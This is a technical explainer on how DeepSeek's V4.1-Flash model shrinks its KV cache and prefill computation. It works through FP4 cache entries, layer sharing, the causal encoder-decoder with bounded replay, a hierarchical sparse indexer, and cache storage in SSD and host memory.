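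The server converts the selected main KV entries back to a larger format before the multiplication, so FP4 saves memory here but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. NVIDIA says its own FP4 format, NVFP4, normally requires Blackwell chips. Entries in DeepSeek's format can also be used on other hardware, because the processor doesn't need to support FP4 when the entries are converted first.

### Why one level of scaling is enough

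Standard NVFP4 has a second scale, a 32-bit number for the whole tensor (the block of numbers stored together). It brings very large or very small numbers into the range that the first scale can handle. DeepSeek dropped the second scale for the main KV because the numbers there cannot get large enough to need it.

The largest value of E2M1 is 6 and the largest E4M3 scale is 448, so without the second scale the format reaches 448 × 6 = 2,688. The normalisation step keeps the entries far below that. It divides the 512 numbers by their root mean square, after which their squares average 1 and add up to 512. The length of the vector is therefore

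√512 ≈ 22.6

and no single number can be larger than the length of the whole vector. A number could reach 22.6 only if the other 511 were all zero.

The bound of about 22.6 still holds when the server rounds the entry, despite two further steps after the normalisation. The layer multiplies each number by a learned weight, but the largest of these weights in the trained model is about 1. The layer also rotates part of the vector to mark the position, which leaves the vector's length unchanged. During training, DeepSeek's researchers saw no number much above 10.

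The format's range is more than 100 times the bound. DeepSeek reports no measurable loss of accuracy from leaving out the second scale. Leaving it out saves almost no memory, because there was only one per tensor, but it simplifies the cache's layout.

V4.1-Flash also stores all 512 numbers in FP4, including the 64 that carry position, which V4-Flash keeps in 16 bits. The server rounds the numbers after the rotation. Rounding before it was only marginally more accurate in DeepSeek's experiments and would have added work to every decode step.

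### Training with the rounding built in

A model trained only with precise numbers may do badly when a server rounds each number in its cache to one of 15 values. DeepSeek therefore used quantisation-aware training, which rounds the numbers during training as the server will, so that the model's parameters adapt to the rounding errors. DeepSeek had already used this method for the FP4 indexer queries and keys in V4-Flash. For V4.1-Flash, it extended the method to the main KV during post-training.

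Rounding interferes with training, which relies on calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the result. A tiny change usually leaves a rounded number unchanged, so the parameter would seem to have no effect. LMSYS describes the usual remedy, which it built into Miles, a program for training the model further with reinforcement learning. Miles rounds the numbers when computing the model's output but ignores the rounding when calculating how to adjust the parameters.

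LMSYS also measured how closely the training program reproduces the server's results. Over the first 80 steps of a run on mathematics problems, the two programs' probabilities for the same token differed by about 2 percent on average, and the gap did not keep growing. This suggests that the simulated rounding is close to the real rounding, although rounding is only one of several possible causes of such a gap. The answers had at most about 2,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about very long texts.

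### Why the sliding window stays in FP8

DeepSeek kept the sliding-window KV in FP8 because it is more sensitive to rounding, and this takes little extra memory. If each window entry takes up 576 bytes, as in V4-Flash, the 40 windows fill 40 × 128 × 576 bytes, or 2.9 megabytes per session. Halving the size of the entries would save about 1.5 megabytes, roughly the size of the global KV for 1,700 tokens. In a session of 100,000 tokens, that would be less than 2 percent of the cache.

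### The 890 bytes, step by step

These details are enough to derive DeepSeek's figure from the published configuration. A main entry has 512 numbers of four bits each and one scale byte for every 16 numbers:

512 ÷ 2 + 512 ÷ 16 = 256 + 32 = 288 bytes

An indexer key takes 64 + 4 = 68 bytes, as in V4-Flash, so a main entry and its key together take 356 bytes. The three source layers in the encoder write one such entry for every two tokens, and the source layer in the decoder writes one for every token:

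3 × 356 ÷ 2 + 356 = 534 + 356 = 890 bytes per token

The result matches DeepSeek's figure to the byte, so the assumptions about formats are very likely correct. If the indexer keys had a scale for every 16 numbers, for example, the total would be 900 bytes.

Layer 20 accounts for 40 percent of the global KV, because it stores an entry for each token. The indexer keys take up 170 of the 890 bytes, or 19 percent, compared with about 10 percent in V4-Flash. Their share has grown because they were already in FP4 and could not shrink as much.

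For one million tokens, the global KV takes 890 megabytes and contains 2.5 million entries. V4-Flash would need about 3.5 gigabytes for the same context. At V4.1-Flash's maximum context of 1,048,576 tokens, the global KV takes 933 megabytes.

The sliding windows take up additional memory. The next table includes them for both models, again at 576 bytes per window entry, and shows how the ratio between the two runtime caches depends on the length of the text.

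| Tokens in context | V4-Flash, megabytes | V4.1-Flash, megabytes | V4.1-Flash as a share of V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 58% |
| 18,000 | 65.6 | 19.0 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 350 | 92 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,474 | 893 | 26% |

"One-quarter" is thus a good description from roughly 100,000 tokens upwards and a fair one for the example session. For a short question the saving is less than half, but this matters little in practice because such a request needs only a few megabytes with either model.

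The 890-byte figure also depends on the serving software. SGLang stores the main KV in FP4, while vLLM's settings for several Blackwell systems select an FP8 cache and use FP4 only for the indexer keys. For NVIDIA's older H200 chip, vLLM gives a cache of 38.5 GiB per processor for about 20 million tokens, which works out at roughly 2,070 bytes per token, more than twice DeepSeek's figure. If the main entries were in V4-Flash's format, the global KV would account for 1,610 of those bytes, and the sliding windows would need space too.

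### How much comes from sharing and how much from FP4

The same figure of 1,610 bytes helps divide the fourfold saving into its parts. It is the cache size per token for a model with V4.1-Flash's layers and V4-Flash's number formats, which would store 2.5 entries per token, each with 576 bytes of main KV and a 68-byte indexer key.

| Design | Bytes per token | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
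| V4-Flash | 3,471 | – |
| V4.1-Flash's layers, V4-Flash's formats | 1,610 | 2.16-fold |
| V4.1-Flash's layers, main KV in FP4 | 890 | 1.81-fold |

The new arrangement of layers thus shrinks the cache by a factor of about 2.2 and FP4 by a factor of about 1.8, for a combined factor of 3.9. Both are needed to reach "one-quarter". The order of the steps hardly changes these factors. If FP4 came first, it would shrink V4-Flash's cache by a factor of 1.81, to 1,914 bytes per token, and the new layers would then shrink it by a factor of 2.15.

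The number of bytes saved is a less reliable measure because it depends on the order in which the changes are counted. In the table's order, the layers save 1,861 bytes and FP4 saves 720, so the layers seem to account for 72 percent of the saving. In the reverse order, the layers save only 1,024 bytes, or 40 percent, because FP4 has already shrunk each entry they remove.

V4.1-Flash cuts the number of layers with global KV from 41 to four, but this reduces the entries per token only by a factor of 2.2 because the model compresses the text much less than V4-Flash does. V4-Flash stores one entry for every four or 128 tokens, depending on the layer, and V4.1-Flash stores one for every one or two. Without sharing, V4.1-Flash's 38 CSA2 layers would produce 18 ÷ 2 + 20 = 29 entries per token, compared with 5.4 in V4-Flash. Sharing reduces the 29 to 2.5, a factor of 11.6, but much of that reduction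 only makes up for the weaker compression.

DeepSeek could have used the sharing to make the cache smaller still. With V4-Flash's four-to-one compression in all four source layers, the global KV would take up 356 bytes per token. The larger cache lets the model select text more precisely. In the upper half, a query can pick out a single token instead of a mixture of eight. But a query still reads at most 512 selected entries, so each selection covers less of the text. Those entries represent about 2,000 tokens in a CSA layer of V4-Flash, about 1,000 in the encoder of V4.1-Flash and 512 in its decoder.

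## How does the model do less computation on long inputs?

V4.1-Flash splits its 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder, so that most input tokens can skip the upper half. DeepSeek calls this design the Causal Encoder-Decoder (CED). According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it nearly halves the computation in prefill. Output tokens still pass through all 40 layers, but an indexer that needs less computation keeps the work per output token from growing much as the text gets longer.

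### Why most of the prompt can skip the upper half

A model needs the top layer's output only for the last token of the prompt, because that is where it predicts the next token. An ordinary model still has to run nearly every layer on every prompt token to fill the cache. For example, layer 30 computes its key and value for token 50 from the vector that layer 29 produced for that token. Layer 29 in turn needs the output of layer 28, and so on down to layer 0.

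CED breaks this chain for the global KV. If *h*ₗ is a token's vector after layer *l*, and *W*ₗ is the matrix that layer *l* uses to compute its cache entry *c*ₗ, then

ordinary model: *c*ₗ = *W*ₗ *h*ₗ₋₁

CED, upper half: *c*ₗ = *W*ₗ *h*₁₉

Every entry in the upper half can therefore be computed directly from the output of layer 19, the last layer of the encoder. DeepSeek gives a second equation of the same form for the weights that merge several tokens into one entry, which V4.1-Flash doesn't need in its upper half.

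Only layer 20 computes the decoder's global KV entries, and the other decoder layers share them. After a prompt token has passed through the encoder, two more matrix products, one for the main entry and one for the indexer key, produce all the global KV the decoder needs for that token.

This is why V4.1-Flash has 8 billion active parameters per input token but 16 billion per output token. V4-Flash has 13 billion for both, so the new model does less computation per input token but more per output token.

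Multiplying tokens by active parameters gives a rough measure of total computation. The example session has 17,100 new input tokens and 1,200 output tokens. In billions, the totals are 17,100 × 8 + 1,200 × 16 = 156,000 for V4.1-Flash and 18,300 × 13 = 237,900 for V4-Flash, so the new model does about a third less computation. It does more than V4-Flash when the output is more than 1.7 times as long as the new input, for example when the model reasons at length about a short question.

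### From YOCO to CED

DeepSeek's researchers took the idea from YOCO, a design that Sun, Dong and colleagues described in *You Only Cache Once* (2024). YOCO splits a model into two halves. The lower half uses sliding windows or another kind of attention whose memory does not grow with the text. Its output supplies a single set of keys and values that all the upper layers attend to. Prefill can stop at the halfway point without changing the model's output.

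YOCO cut prefill for a 512K-token prompt from 180 seconds to less than six. Skipping half the layers accounts for only about a twofold speedup. The rest comes from the lower half of the layers, where the computation for attention grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. At 32K tokens, where attention is a smaller share of the computation, YOCO's prefill was about three times as fast as the ordinary model's.

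Both designs differ from older encoder-decoder models such as T5, whose encoders read the input in both directions. In those models, a new token at the end can change the vectors of all the earlier ones, so, as Sun and colleagues note, the model has to encode the whole conversation again at every turn. V4.1-Flash's encoder is causal (later text never changes earlier vectors), so its cache stays valid at the next turn.

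In CED, three layers in the lower half write their own global KV, so a token's vector can draw on distant text before it reaches the halfway point. In YOCO's lower half, information from distant text has to travel through the windows or a running summary. CED also lets each upper layer have its own matrix *W*ₗ, while YOCO has one pair of matrices for the whole upper half. *SwiftKV* (2024) had already computed the later layers' caches from one earlier layer's output, using each layer's own matrices. V4.1-Flash doesn't use separate matrices, because its upper layers share one cache.

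The remaining difference is that each upper layer in CED keeps a sliding window computed from its own vectors. Local text therefore gets the full depth of the network, but the server can no longer stop exactly halfway through the network.

### CED alone saves no cache memory

In *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), Tirmazi points out that CED alone leaves the cache as large as before. If each upper layer has its own matrices, it must also store its own keys and values, even though all the upper layers compute them from the same vector. YOCO, by contrast, divides the size of the part of the cache that grows with the text by the number of layers.

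Tirmazi trained small versions of these designs, with eight layers and about 14 million parameters, to predict the rooms of a simple video game. The ordinary model and CED each needed 28.3 megabytes of cache for 128 steps of the game, while the YOCO design fitted 1,020 steps into the same memory. CED's prefill, however, was about 1.5 times as fast as the ordinary model's.

The small cache of V4.1-Flash therefore comes from CSA2 and FP4. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits CED with the 11.6-fold reduction that comes from sharing between layers. This seems to contradict Tirmazi because the paper counts the sharing of one cache by many layers as part of CED, while Tirmazi uses the name only for computing the upper layers' entries from the encoder's output.

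### What the stored entries miss

The drawback of skipping the upper half is that the global KV for a prompt token reflects at most 20 layers of processing. An experiment by Leng and colleagues gives some idea of how much it matters where the extra processing happens. They trained 12-layer CED models with up to 340 million parameters and ran four of the layers eight times in a row, either in the encoder or in the decoder.

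Most prompt tokens still pass through only six layers when decoder layers are repeated, but repeating encoder layers raises that number to 34. Output tokens take the same amount of computation in both cases. However, repeating decoder layers improved text prediction only 16 to 40 percent as much as repeating encoder layers did. According to the researchers, this is because extra rounds in the decoder keep reading global entries that no longer change, while extra rounds in the encoder improve the entries.

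So the work that CED cannot skip seems to be the more valuable part. However, the models were tiny by current standards, with a context of only 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek does not repeat layers in V4.1-Flash. Without repetition, the small CED models predicted text slightly better than ordinary models of about the same size, which suggests that entries from halfway up the network can be good enough.

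### Bounded replay in the decoder

The sliding windows in the upper half prevent the model from skipping those layers for the whole prompt. When the model writes its first output token, each upper layer attends to its own entries for the latest 128 tokens. The server can only get these entries by running the upper layers on the end of the prompt.

To compute the decoder's windows exactly, the model would have to start many tokens back. Each token in layer 39's window has a vector that layer 38 computed from its own window of 128 tokens, and so on through the earlier layers. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) gives the rule that information can travel *l* × *w* tokens through *l* layers with a window of *w*. For the 20 decoder layers, this is 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens. DeepSeek never caches the decoder's windows, so an exact method would have to repeat this work for every request.

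Suppose an agent adds 500 tokens of tool output to a long session whose earlier text is in the cache. Counting one layer run on one token as one layer pass, the work in prefill is

- 500 × 40 = 20,000 passes for a plain 40-layer model
- 500 × 20 + 2,560 × 20 = 10,000 + 51,200 = 61,200 for CED with exact windows
- 500 × 20 + 128 × 20 = 10,000 + 2,560 = 12,560 for CED with bounded replay

In bounded replay, DeepSeek's approximation, the server runs the decoder only on the last 128 tokens of the prompt and cuts off local attention at the start of that segment. If the segment starts at position *s*, the token at position *i* attends locally to the positions from max(*s*, *i* − 127) to *i*. The local window therefore grows from one token at the start of the segment to 128 at the end. All 128 tokens can still attend to earlier text through the global KV.

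| New input | Plain 40-layer model | CED, exact windows | CED, bounded replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 20,000 | 61,200 | 12,560 |
| 100,000 tokens | 4,000,000 | 2,051,200 | 2,002,560 |
| Example session (17,100 tokens in four requests) | 684,000 | 546,800 | 352,240 |

For a 100,000-token prompt, the method of filling the windows makes little difference, because 51,200 passes are a small addition to two million. For a 500-token turn, the exact method would take three times as much computation as the plain model. CED with exact windows takes less computation than the plain model only when a request brings more than 2,560 new tokens, and two of the four requests in the example session bring fewer. With bounded replay, the threshold drops to 128 tokens.

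The count for the exact method is simple and leaves out a possible saving. A server could run the higher decoder layers on fewer tokens, since only layer 20 needs the whole stretch, but the windows would still take about 27,000 passes. The server would also need the encoder's output for the 2,060 older tokens, and would have to run the encoder on them again if it had not kept that output. All the CED figures assume that the encoder's sliding-window KV from the previous turn is still in memory. If it is missing, DeepSeek replays 128 tokens through the encoder too, which adds 2,560 passes.

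Unlike YOCO's early exit, this one is approximate. DeepSeek's researchers justify it with earlier work that found the effective reach of stacked windows to be much shorter than the theoretical reach. They report a negligible effect on answer quality. They also simulated the replay during post-training so that the model could adapt to the approximate windows.

SGLang's version differs slightly from the count above. It runs layers 0 to 20 on the whole prompt and layers 21 to 39 on the last 128 tokens, for a total of 12,932 passes for the 500-token turn. Based on the number of passes, prefill for 8K-token prompts should be about 1.9 times as fast as with all 40 layers, but LMSYS measured speedups of 1.37 to 1.56 times, depending on the processor. With this option on, SGLang cannot report the probability the model assigns to each input token, because most of those tokens never reach the top layer.

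### The Hierarchical Sparse Indexer

The amount of computation depends on more than the number of layer passes, because a pass through a layer with an indexer takes more work as the text grows. In prefill, this applies to the encoder's three Full layers. For a token one million tokens into a prompt, each of these layers scores half a million entries, for a total of 1.5 million. V4-Flash scores 5.25 million, and its indexers have twice as many heads, so V4.1-Flash does about a seventh of the arithmetic for scoring. The total scoring work still grows with the square of the prompt's length.

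In decode, all eight layers with an indexer come into play, and the five in the decoder have one entry for every token. DeepSeek therefore lets only the first of these five search the whole text, a method it calls the Hierarchical Sparse Indexer. It works as follows:

1. Layer 20 scores every position and selects the best 512 for its own attention.
2. It also divides the positions into blocks of eight and gives each block the highest score of any position in it.
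3. The 2,048 best blocks form a pool of 2,048 × 8 = 16,384 candidates.
4. Layers 24, 28, 32 and 36 score only these candidates, each with its own query, and each selects its own 512.

A block's score is the highest of its tokens' scores, not their average, so one strong match keeps the other seven tokens in its block. For example, a token that matches the name of the failing test brings the surrounding code into the pool. SGLang also always keeps the newest block.

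As LMSYS notes, the pool excludes nothing until there are more than 16,384 positions. The example session ends with 2,250 blocks, so the pool excludes 202 of them, about 9 percent of the text, from the later layers. At the maximum context of 1,048,576 tokens, the pool covers one position in 64.

| Layers | Entries scored per output token, no pool | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 and 14 | 1,572,864 | 1,572,864 |
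| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 24, 28, 32 and 36 | 4,194,304 | 65,536 |
| Total | 6,815,744 | 2,686,976 |

The pool thus removes 61 percent of the scoring at full length. The processor also reads less of the cache. At 68 bytes per indexer key, it reads 183 megabytes of keys for each output token instead of 463.

Other researchers had already tried searching in two stages. In *HISA* (2026), which DeepSeek cites, an indexer scores a summary of each block and then the individual tokens in the best blocks, so it avoids scoring every token. It works in existing models such as V3.2 and GLM-5 without further training. DeepSeek's version needs no block summaries because it reuses scores that layer 20 has to compute anyway, but the decoder still has to search the full text once. DeepSeek introduced the pool during post-training, which lets the later indexers learn to work with it. If layer 20 gives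 a passage a low score, no later layer can select that passage from the decoder's global KV.

### How decode computation grows with the text

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's computation per output token rises by only a quarter when the context grows 256-fold, from 4K to 1M tokens. No layer attends to more than 640 entries, including the window, so only the indexers' scoring keeps growing with the context. The increase is much larger for V4-Flash, because its 20 HCA layers each attend to about 8,200 entries at 1M tokens and its indexers need about four times as much arithmetic as V4.1-Flash's at that length.

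A rough calculation comes close to DeepSeek's figure. One score takes about 8,200 operations (32 heads × 128 numbers × one multiplication and one addition), so 2.7 million scores take 22 billion. DeepSeek counts an FP8 operation as half a BF16 operation and an FP4 operation as a quarter, so these 22 billion FP4 operations count as 5.5 billion. Running 16 billion active parameters takes about 32 billion operations, or 16 billion after weighting if they all run in FP8. Attention to the selected entries adds roughly 3 billion. Scoring at full length adds 5.5 billion to this total of about 19 billion, an increase of just under 30 percent. Without the candidate pool, the increase would be more than 70 percent.

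The weighting greatly affects this result, and if every operation counted the same, the increase would be about 60 percent. Counting an FP4 operation as a quarter of a BF16 operation makes sense for processors that run FP4 four times as fast, but on a processor without FP4 arithmetic, processing time would rise more steeply with context length than DeepSeek's figure suggests.

### Drafting five tokens at a time

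V4.1-Flash also comes with DSpark, a small network that drafts five tokens at a time for the main model to verify in a single pass. In *DSpark*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain that the server accepts a drafted token *x* with probability min(1, *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)), where *p* is the main model's probability for the token and *q* is the drafter's. At the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft and uses a token from the main model instead. This rule keeps the output probabilities exactly the same as without drafting. Verifying a few extra tokens takes hardly any time on a lightly loaded server, but on a busy one the rejected tokens use capacity that other requests need. DSpark therefore estimates how likely each token is to pass and submits fewer of them when the load is high. In DeepSeek's V4-Flash service, each user received text 60 to 85 percent faster than with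 the previous method, at the same total throughput. DSpark speeds up generation but slightly increases the computation per token, because the main model also processes the drafted tokens it rejects.

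## How does the cache kept on SSD fall to one-eighth?

The cache kept on SSD falls to one-eighth because of a fourfold cut in global KV and because DeepSeek's servers no longer write sliding-window KV to SSD. How much the second change saves depends on how people use the service.

### What the V4 servers kept for reuse

To resume a session, a server needs the global KV for all the earlier text and each layer's window entries for the last 128 tokens of that text. Global KV is easy to store because an entry stays valid wherever the session resumes, so the V4 servers wrote all of it to disk. After a cache hit, they reused it up to the last complete group of tokens and recomputed the rest, which was at most 127 tokens because V4's largest groups cover 128.

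The windows are harder to store because they move with the text. To resume from any position, a server would have to keep window entries for every token. *DeepSeek-V4* puts their volume at about eight times that of the compressed entries. In V4-Flash, all 43 layers have a window, so each token has 43 window entries, compared with an average of 5.4 compressed ones. The paper describes three ways of handling the window entries.

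| Policy | Window KV on disk | Tokens to recompute after a cache hit |
|---|---|---|
| Full caching | Entries for every token | None |
| Periodic checkpoints | Entries for the latest 128 tokens, saved once every *p* tokens | Up to *p* |
| Zero caching | None | 128 × number of layers |

With full caching, the drives write far more than they ever read back, because a hit reads only the entries for the last 128 tokens. The cloud company Together AI still chose this policy when it first set up V4. According to its *Serving DeepSeek V4*, it accepted a larger cache to keep the reuse of earlier text simple while the rest of the software was still maturing.

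DeepSeek combined the policies in its own V4 service. It saved a snapshot of the windows at the end of each request's prompt and another at the end of the output. The first lets a user have the same prompt answered again, and the second lets the conversation continue. According to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, a guide for API customers from the V4 period, the servers also saved a snapshot where they detected that several requests had the same opening, and at fixed intervals in long texts.

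The positions of the snapshots determined which requests could hit the cache. Suppose a user sends a financial report with a question about its key figures, and then the same report with a question about profitability. Under the guide's rules, the second request misses because no snapshot exists at the end of the report, where the two requests diverge. The servers then detect the shared opening and save a snapshot at the end of it, so a third question about the report gets a hit.

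One V4-Flash snapshot contains all 43 windows and takes up 3.2 megabytes. Each request therefore added about 6.3 megabytes of window KV, even if it contained little text. The blogger yiliu30 explains that vLLM uses 584 bytes per entry instead of 576 because it adds seven bytes of scale factors and one byte of padding, but a snapshot still rounds to 3.2 megabytes.

DeepSeek gave the V4 service enough SSD space to keep both kinds of KV for more than 72 hours under typical workloads. When space ran out, the servers deleted the least recently used entries first.

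### Three days of storage for a few minutes of use

A snapshot is rarely useful once the session has continued past it. By the end of the example session, the four requests have left eight snapshots, which take up 25 megabytes. If the programmer continues the conversation, the server reads only the last one. The snapshot before it is useful if the programmer wants the final report written again, and the other six are very unlikely to be read.

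*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the same pattern in the V4 service. Requests reused window KV only within minutes, during an active session, but sometimes reused global KV much later. Storing both for three days filled nearly half of the persistent cache with entries that were mostly no longer useful.

DeepSeek could have deleted the snapshots and recomputed the windows when a session resumed. As with the decoder's windows, an exact reconstruction has to start 128 tokens further back for every layer. V4-Flash has 43 layers, so 43 × 128 = 5,504 tokens would have to pass through the whole model. If the user's next message had 500 tokens, the model would process 6,004 tokens instead of 500, 12 times as many. DeepSeek's researchers say the extra computation "proved prohibitive" in production.

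Together AI makes the same calculation but judges the trade less harshly. It estimates that the 61-layer V4-Pro would have to reprocess roughly 8,000 tokens, and thinks the trade can make sense for a text of a million tokens. The two judgements are compatible. Reprocessing 8,000 tokens takes much less computation than running prefill on a million, but much more than processing a short new message, and an agent's session consists largely of short new messages.

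### A short-lived pool in host memory

For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek moved the window KV into a shared pool of host memory, to which each machine contributes 10 percent of its DRAM. Entries expire after a few minutes, freeing space for new sessions. Global KV stays in the persistent cache, and DeepSeek now guarantees that it will be kept for at least 72 hours. In the V4 service, typical workloads allowed 72 hours, but DeepSeek did not guarantee it. The customer guide described the cache more cautiously, as "best-effort" with a usual lifetime of a few hours to a few days.

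The pool can be small because its size depends on how long entries stay in it:

snapshots held = snapshots saved per second × lifetime in seconds

DeepSeek does not give the exact lifetime. If it is five minutes, the pool holds 1/864 as many snapshots as a store that receives them at the same rate but keeps them for 72 hours.

Each snapshot is also smaller than before. Since the servers never cache the decoder's windows, a snapshot covers only the 20 encoder layers. With 128 entries per layer and 576 bytes per entry, it takes about 1.5 megabytes. A machine with 2 terabytes of host memory would contribute 200 gigabytes, enough for about 136,000 snapshots. If each snapshot is kept for five minutes, the machine could take in about 450 new ones per second. DeepSeek reports that the pool serves the vast majority of active sessions.

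Part of the SSD saving therefore comes from using host memory instead, which is more expensive. The pool is tiny compared with the SSD space it replaces, but it takes up a tenth of the DRAM in every machine, which the one-eighth figure leaves out. The Engram tables also need space in this memory, since DeepSeek's servers fetch their entries from there too.

### Encoder bounded replay

The pool works only if the servers can cope cheaply when an entry has expired. Suppose the programmer comes back the next morning and sends a new message of 500 tokens. The session so far has 18,300 tokens, made up of the 18,000 tokens of the last input and the 300-token report. The global KV is still on SSD, but last night's window snapshot is gone. The server then uses encoder bounded replay:

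1. It loads the global KV for the 18,300 tokens, about 16 megabytes.
2. It takes the last 128 of these tokens, at positions 18,173 to 18,300, and puts them in front of the 500 new ones.
3. It runs the encoder on all 628 tokens. The 128 replayed tokens attend locally only to one another, but they can still reach earlier text through the stored global KV.
4. Each encoder layer computes window entries for the replayed tokens. It does not recompute or overwrite their global KV.
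5. For the 500 new tokens, the encoder produces both window KV and global KV. The first of these tokens read the rebuilt windows.

The decoder then runs on the last 128 tokens of the prompt, as in every prefill. According to LMSYS, SGLang uses the same procedure for the encoder and also leaves the stored global KV unchanged.

The next table compares the extra work with that of exact reconstruction, in layer passes.

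| Method | Tokens to replay | Layers | Layer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, exact | 5,504 | 43 | 236,672 |
| V4.1-Flash's encoder, exact | 2,560 | 20 | 51,200 |
| V4.1-Flash's encoder, bounded replay | 128 | 20 | 2,560 |

With the windows still in memory, prefill for the 500-token message would take 12,560 passes. A miss with bounded replay adds about 20 percent to that, while exact reconstruction of the encoder's windows would multiply it by five. DeepSeek calls such misses infrequent but does not publish a rate. Because each miss with bounded replay adds so little computation, the rate has little effect on the total.

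### Why the result is approximate

As in the decoder, local attention doesn't reach back past the start of the replayed segment, so the rebuilt windows differ from the originals. When the model first processed token 18,173, each layer could attend to that token and the 127 before it, but in the replay it can attend only to the token itself. Only the last replayed token, 18,300, has a full window.

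Layer 0 computes each token's window entry before the token attends to any others, so all 128 of its entries are exact. The entries in layer 1 depend on what layer 0 read from its window, so only the entry for token 18,300 is exact. From layer 2 onwards, every entry is approximate, because even token 18,300 reads entries that differ from the originals.

The oldest replayed tokens have the least accurate local context, and they leave the window first. After 127 new tokens, the window contains no replayed ones. The replayed tokens still have some influence, because the new tokens' vectors were computed partly from them. DeepSeek's researchers report that the replay barely affects answer quality.

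The new tokens' cache entries also depend on where the cache hit ends. Suppose a second programmer sends the same 18,800 tokens at once, with nothing in the cache. The encoder then processes the last 500 tokens with complete windows, and their global KV differs slightly from the first programmer's. If a hit ended at token 16,500 instead of 18,300, and the windows were missing there, the replay would introduce its approximation at that point and produce a third version of these entries.

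The persistent cache stores these entries like any others, so the small differences carry over to any later request that reuses them, and another miss later would add more. Two requests with identical text can therefore give slightly different probabilities for the next token, even if the serving software always picks the most probable one. This matters little to a programmer fixing a test, but it makes an experiment harder to repeat exactly.

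In return, a cache hit no longer needs a window snapshot at the matching position. In the financial report example, the server could reuse the report's global KV for the second question and rebuild the windows from the report's last 128 tokens. DeepSeek's researchers point out that prefix caching with this method depends only on global KV. The method could therefore increase cache hits as well as save storage.

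Outside DeepSeek, the method is newer and less settled. In SGLang's launch version, operators had to turn on encoder replay themselves and could not use it with speculative decoding, the kind of drafting DSpark does. According to SGLang's current guide, decoder replay is on by default in supported configurations, but encoder replay requires separate validation.

### One-half times one-quarter

If window KV made up a share *s* of the old persistent cache, global KV made up the remaining 1 − *s*. V4.1-Flash's servers keep only the global KV, at a quarter of its former size, so

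new size ÷ old size = (1 − *s*) ÷ 4

With *s* = 0.5, this gives DeepSeek's one-eighth. Both factors are rounded slightly in DeepSeek's favour. The global KV shrinks 3.9-fold, and DeepSeek describes the old window share as "nearly half". If that means 45 to 50 percent, the cache falls to between 1/7.1 and 1/7.8 of its former size.

The fourfold reduction holds for any text, but *s* depends on the workload. The new cache is one-fifth the size of the old one at *s* = 0.2, and one-quarter the size at *s* = 0, where the old servers stored no window KV.

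Short turns raise *s* because every request used to leave two snapshots of fixed size, while the global KV grew only with new text. The next table shows this for 18,300 tokens of text, the length of the example session, split across different numbers of requests. It assumes that the servers save two snapshots per request and keep everything for the same time.

| Requests | New tokens per request, on average | V4-Flash, window KV (MB) | V4-Flash, global KV (MB) | *s* | V4.1-Flash, global KV (MB) | New size ÷ old size |
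|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,300 | 6.3 | 63.5 | 9% | 16.3 | 1/4.3 |
| 4 | 4,575 | 25.4 | 63.5 | 29% | 16.3 | 1/5.5 |
| 10 | 1,830 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 50% | 16.3 | 1/7.8 |
| 40 | 458 | 253.6 | 63.5 | 80% | 16.3 | 1/19 |

The example session has four requests, so its persistent cache would shrink to between a fifth and a sixth of its original size. An agent that works through the same amount of text in 40 small steps would get a far larger reduction than DeepSeek's figure. A user who sends one long document would get little more than the fourfold reduction.

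The introduction to DeepSeek's report compares the persistent caches "at the same sequence length", but that condition is not enough, because all four rows of the table have the same length. The workloads must also be identical, as the report's storage section specifies.

The calculation also gives a rough estimate of how many tokens each request to DeepSeek added to the store. Two snapshots take up as much space as the global KV of about 1,830 tokens. If the servers saved only these two per request, a window share just under one-half means that the average request added about 2,000 tokens, counting both input and output. The real average may be higher, since the servers also saved snapshots at shared openings and in long texts.

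Text shared between sessions raises *s*, as short turns do. Many sessions with the same agent begin with identical instructions and tool descriptions, and a server needs to store the global KV for these only once. If 8,000 tokens of the example session are shared, the session's own global KV in V4-Flash falls to about 36 megabytes and the window share rises from 29 to 41 percent. The new cache is then 1/6.7 the size of the old one instead of 1/5.5.

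Other companies would start from a different *s* because they managed their storage differently. With full caching, V4-Flash stores 43 × 576 = 24,768 bytes of window KV and 3,471 bytes of global KV per token, so *s* is 88 percent. An operator who switched from that policy to V4.1-Flash with encoder replay would need about 1/32 as much space. An operator who had already used zero caching would need a quarter as much storage and would avoid most of the computation for rebuilding windows. Some operators keep their persistent cache in host memory, which SGLang supports through its HiCache option, and they would see the reduction there instead of on SSD.

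Without encoder replay, an operator running V4.1-Flash still has to store window snapshots, which take up a larger share of the cache now that the global KV is so small. In the ten-request session, two encoder snapshots per request would add 29.5 megabytes to the 16.3 megabytes of global KV. The snapshots would then make up 64 percent of the persistent cache, and the total would be 36 percent of the size of V4-Flash's instead of 13 percent.

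## How much memory does a whole deployment need, and what have others measured?

V4.1-Flash has a smaller cache than V4-Flash but much larger weights. The published files take up 510 gigabytes, about three times as much as V4-Flash's, and a server needs room for them before it can hold any cache. V4.1-Flash therefore saves HBM overall only if a server caches enough tokens at once.

### What fills the 510 gigabytes

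vLLM's guide to V4.1-Flash breaks the files down by component. It gives the sizes in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7 percent larger than gigabytes. The table converts them.

| Component | Format | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts, including those of DSpark | MXFP4 | 278.6 |
| Engram tables | FP8 | 196.6 |
| Attention, routers and other dense parts | FP8 | 7.4 |
| Token embeddings, output layer, normalisation weights | BF16 and 32-bit | 4.2 |
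| Scale factors | 8-bit | 23.5 |
| Total | | 510.3 |

vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, the matching guide for the older model, puts the April preview at about 160 gigabytes and the official July version at about 167. The difference is DSpark, the drafting network, which the July files include. NVIDIA (2026) lists that version with 304 billion parameters instead of the usual 284 billion. V4.1-Flash's files also include DSpark, so 167 gigabytes is the fairer baseline.

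From V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash, the parameter count grew 2.6-fold, from 284 to 748 billion (without DSpark), but the files grew 3.1-fold. The files grew faster because the Engram tables use eight bits per number, while both models store their experts at four.

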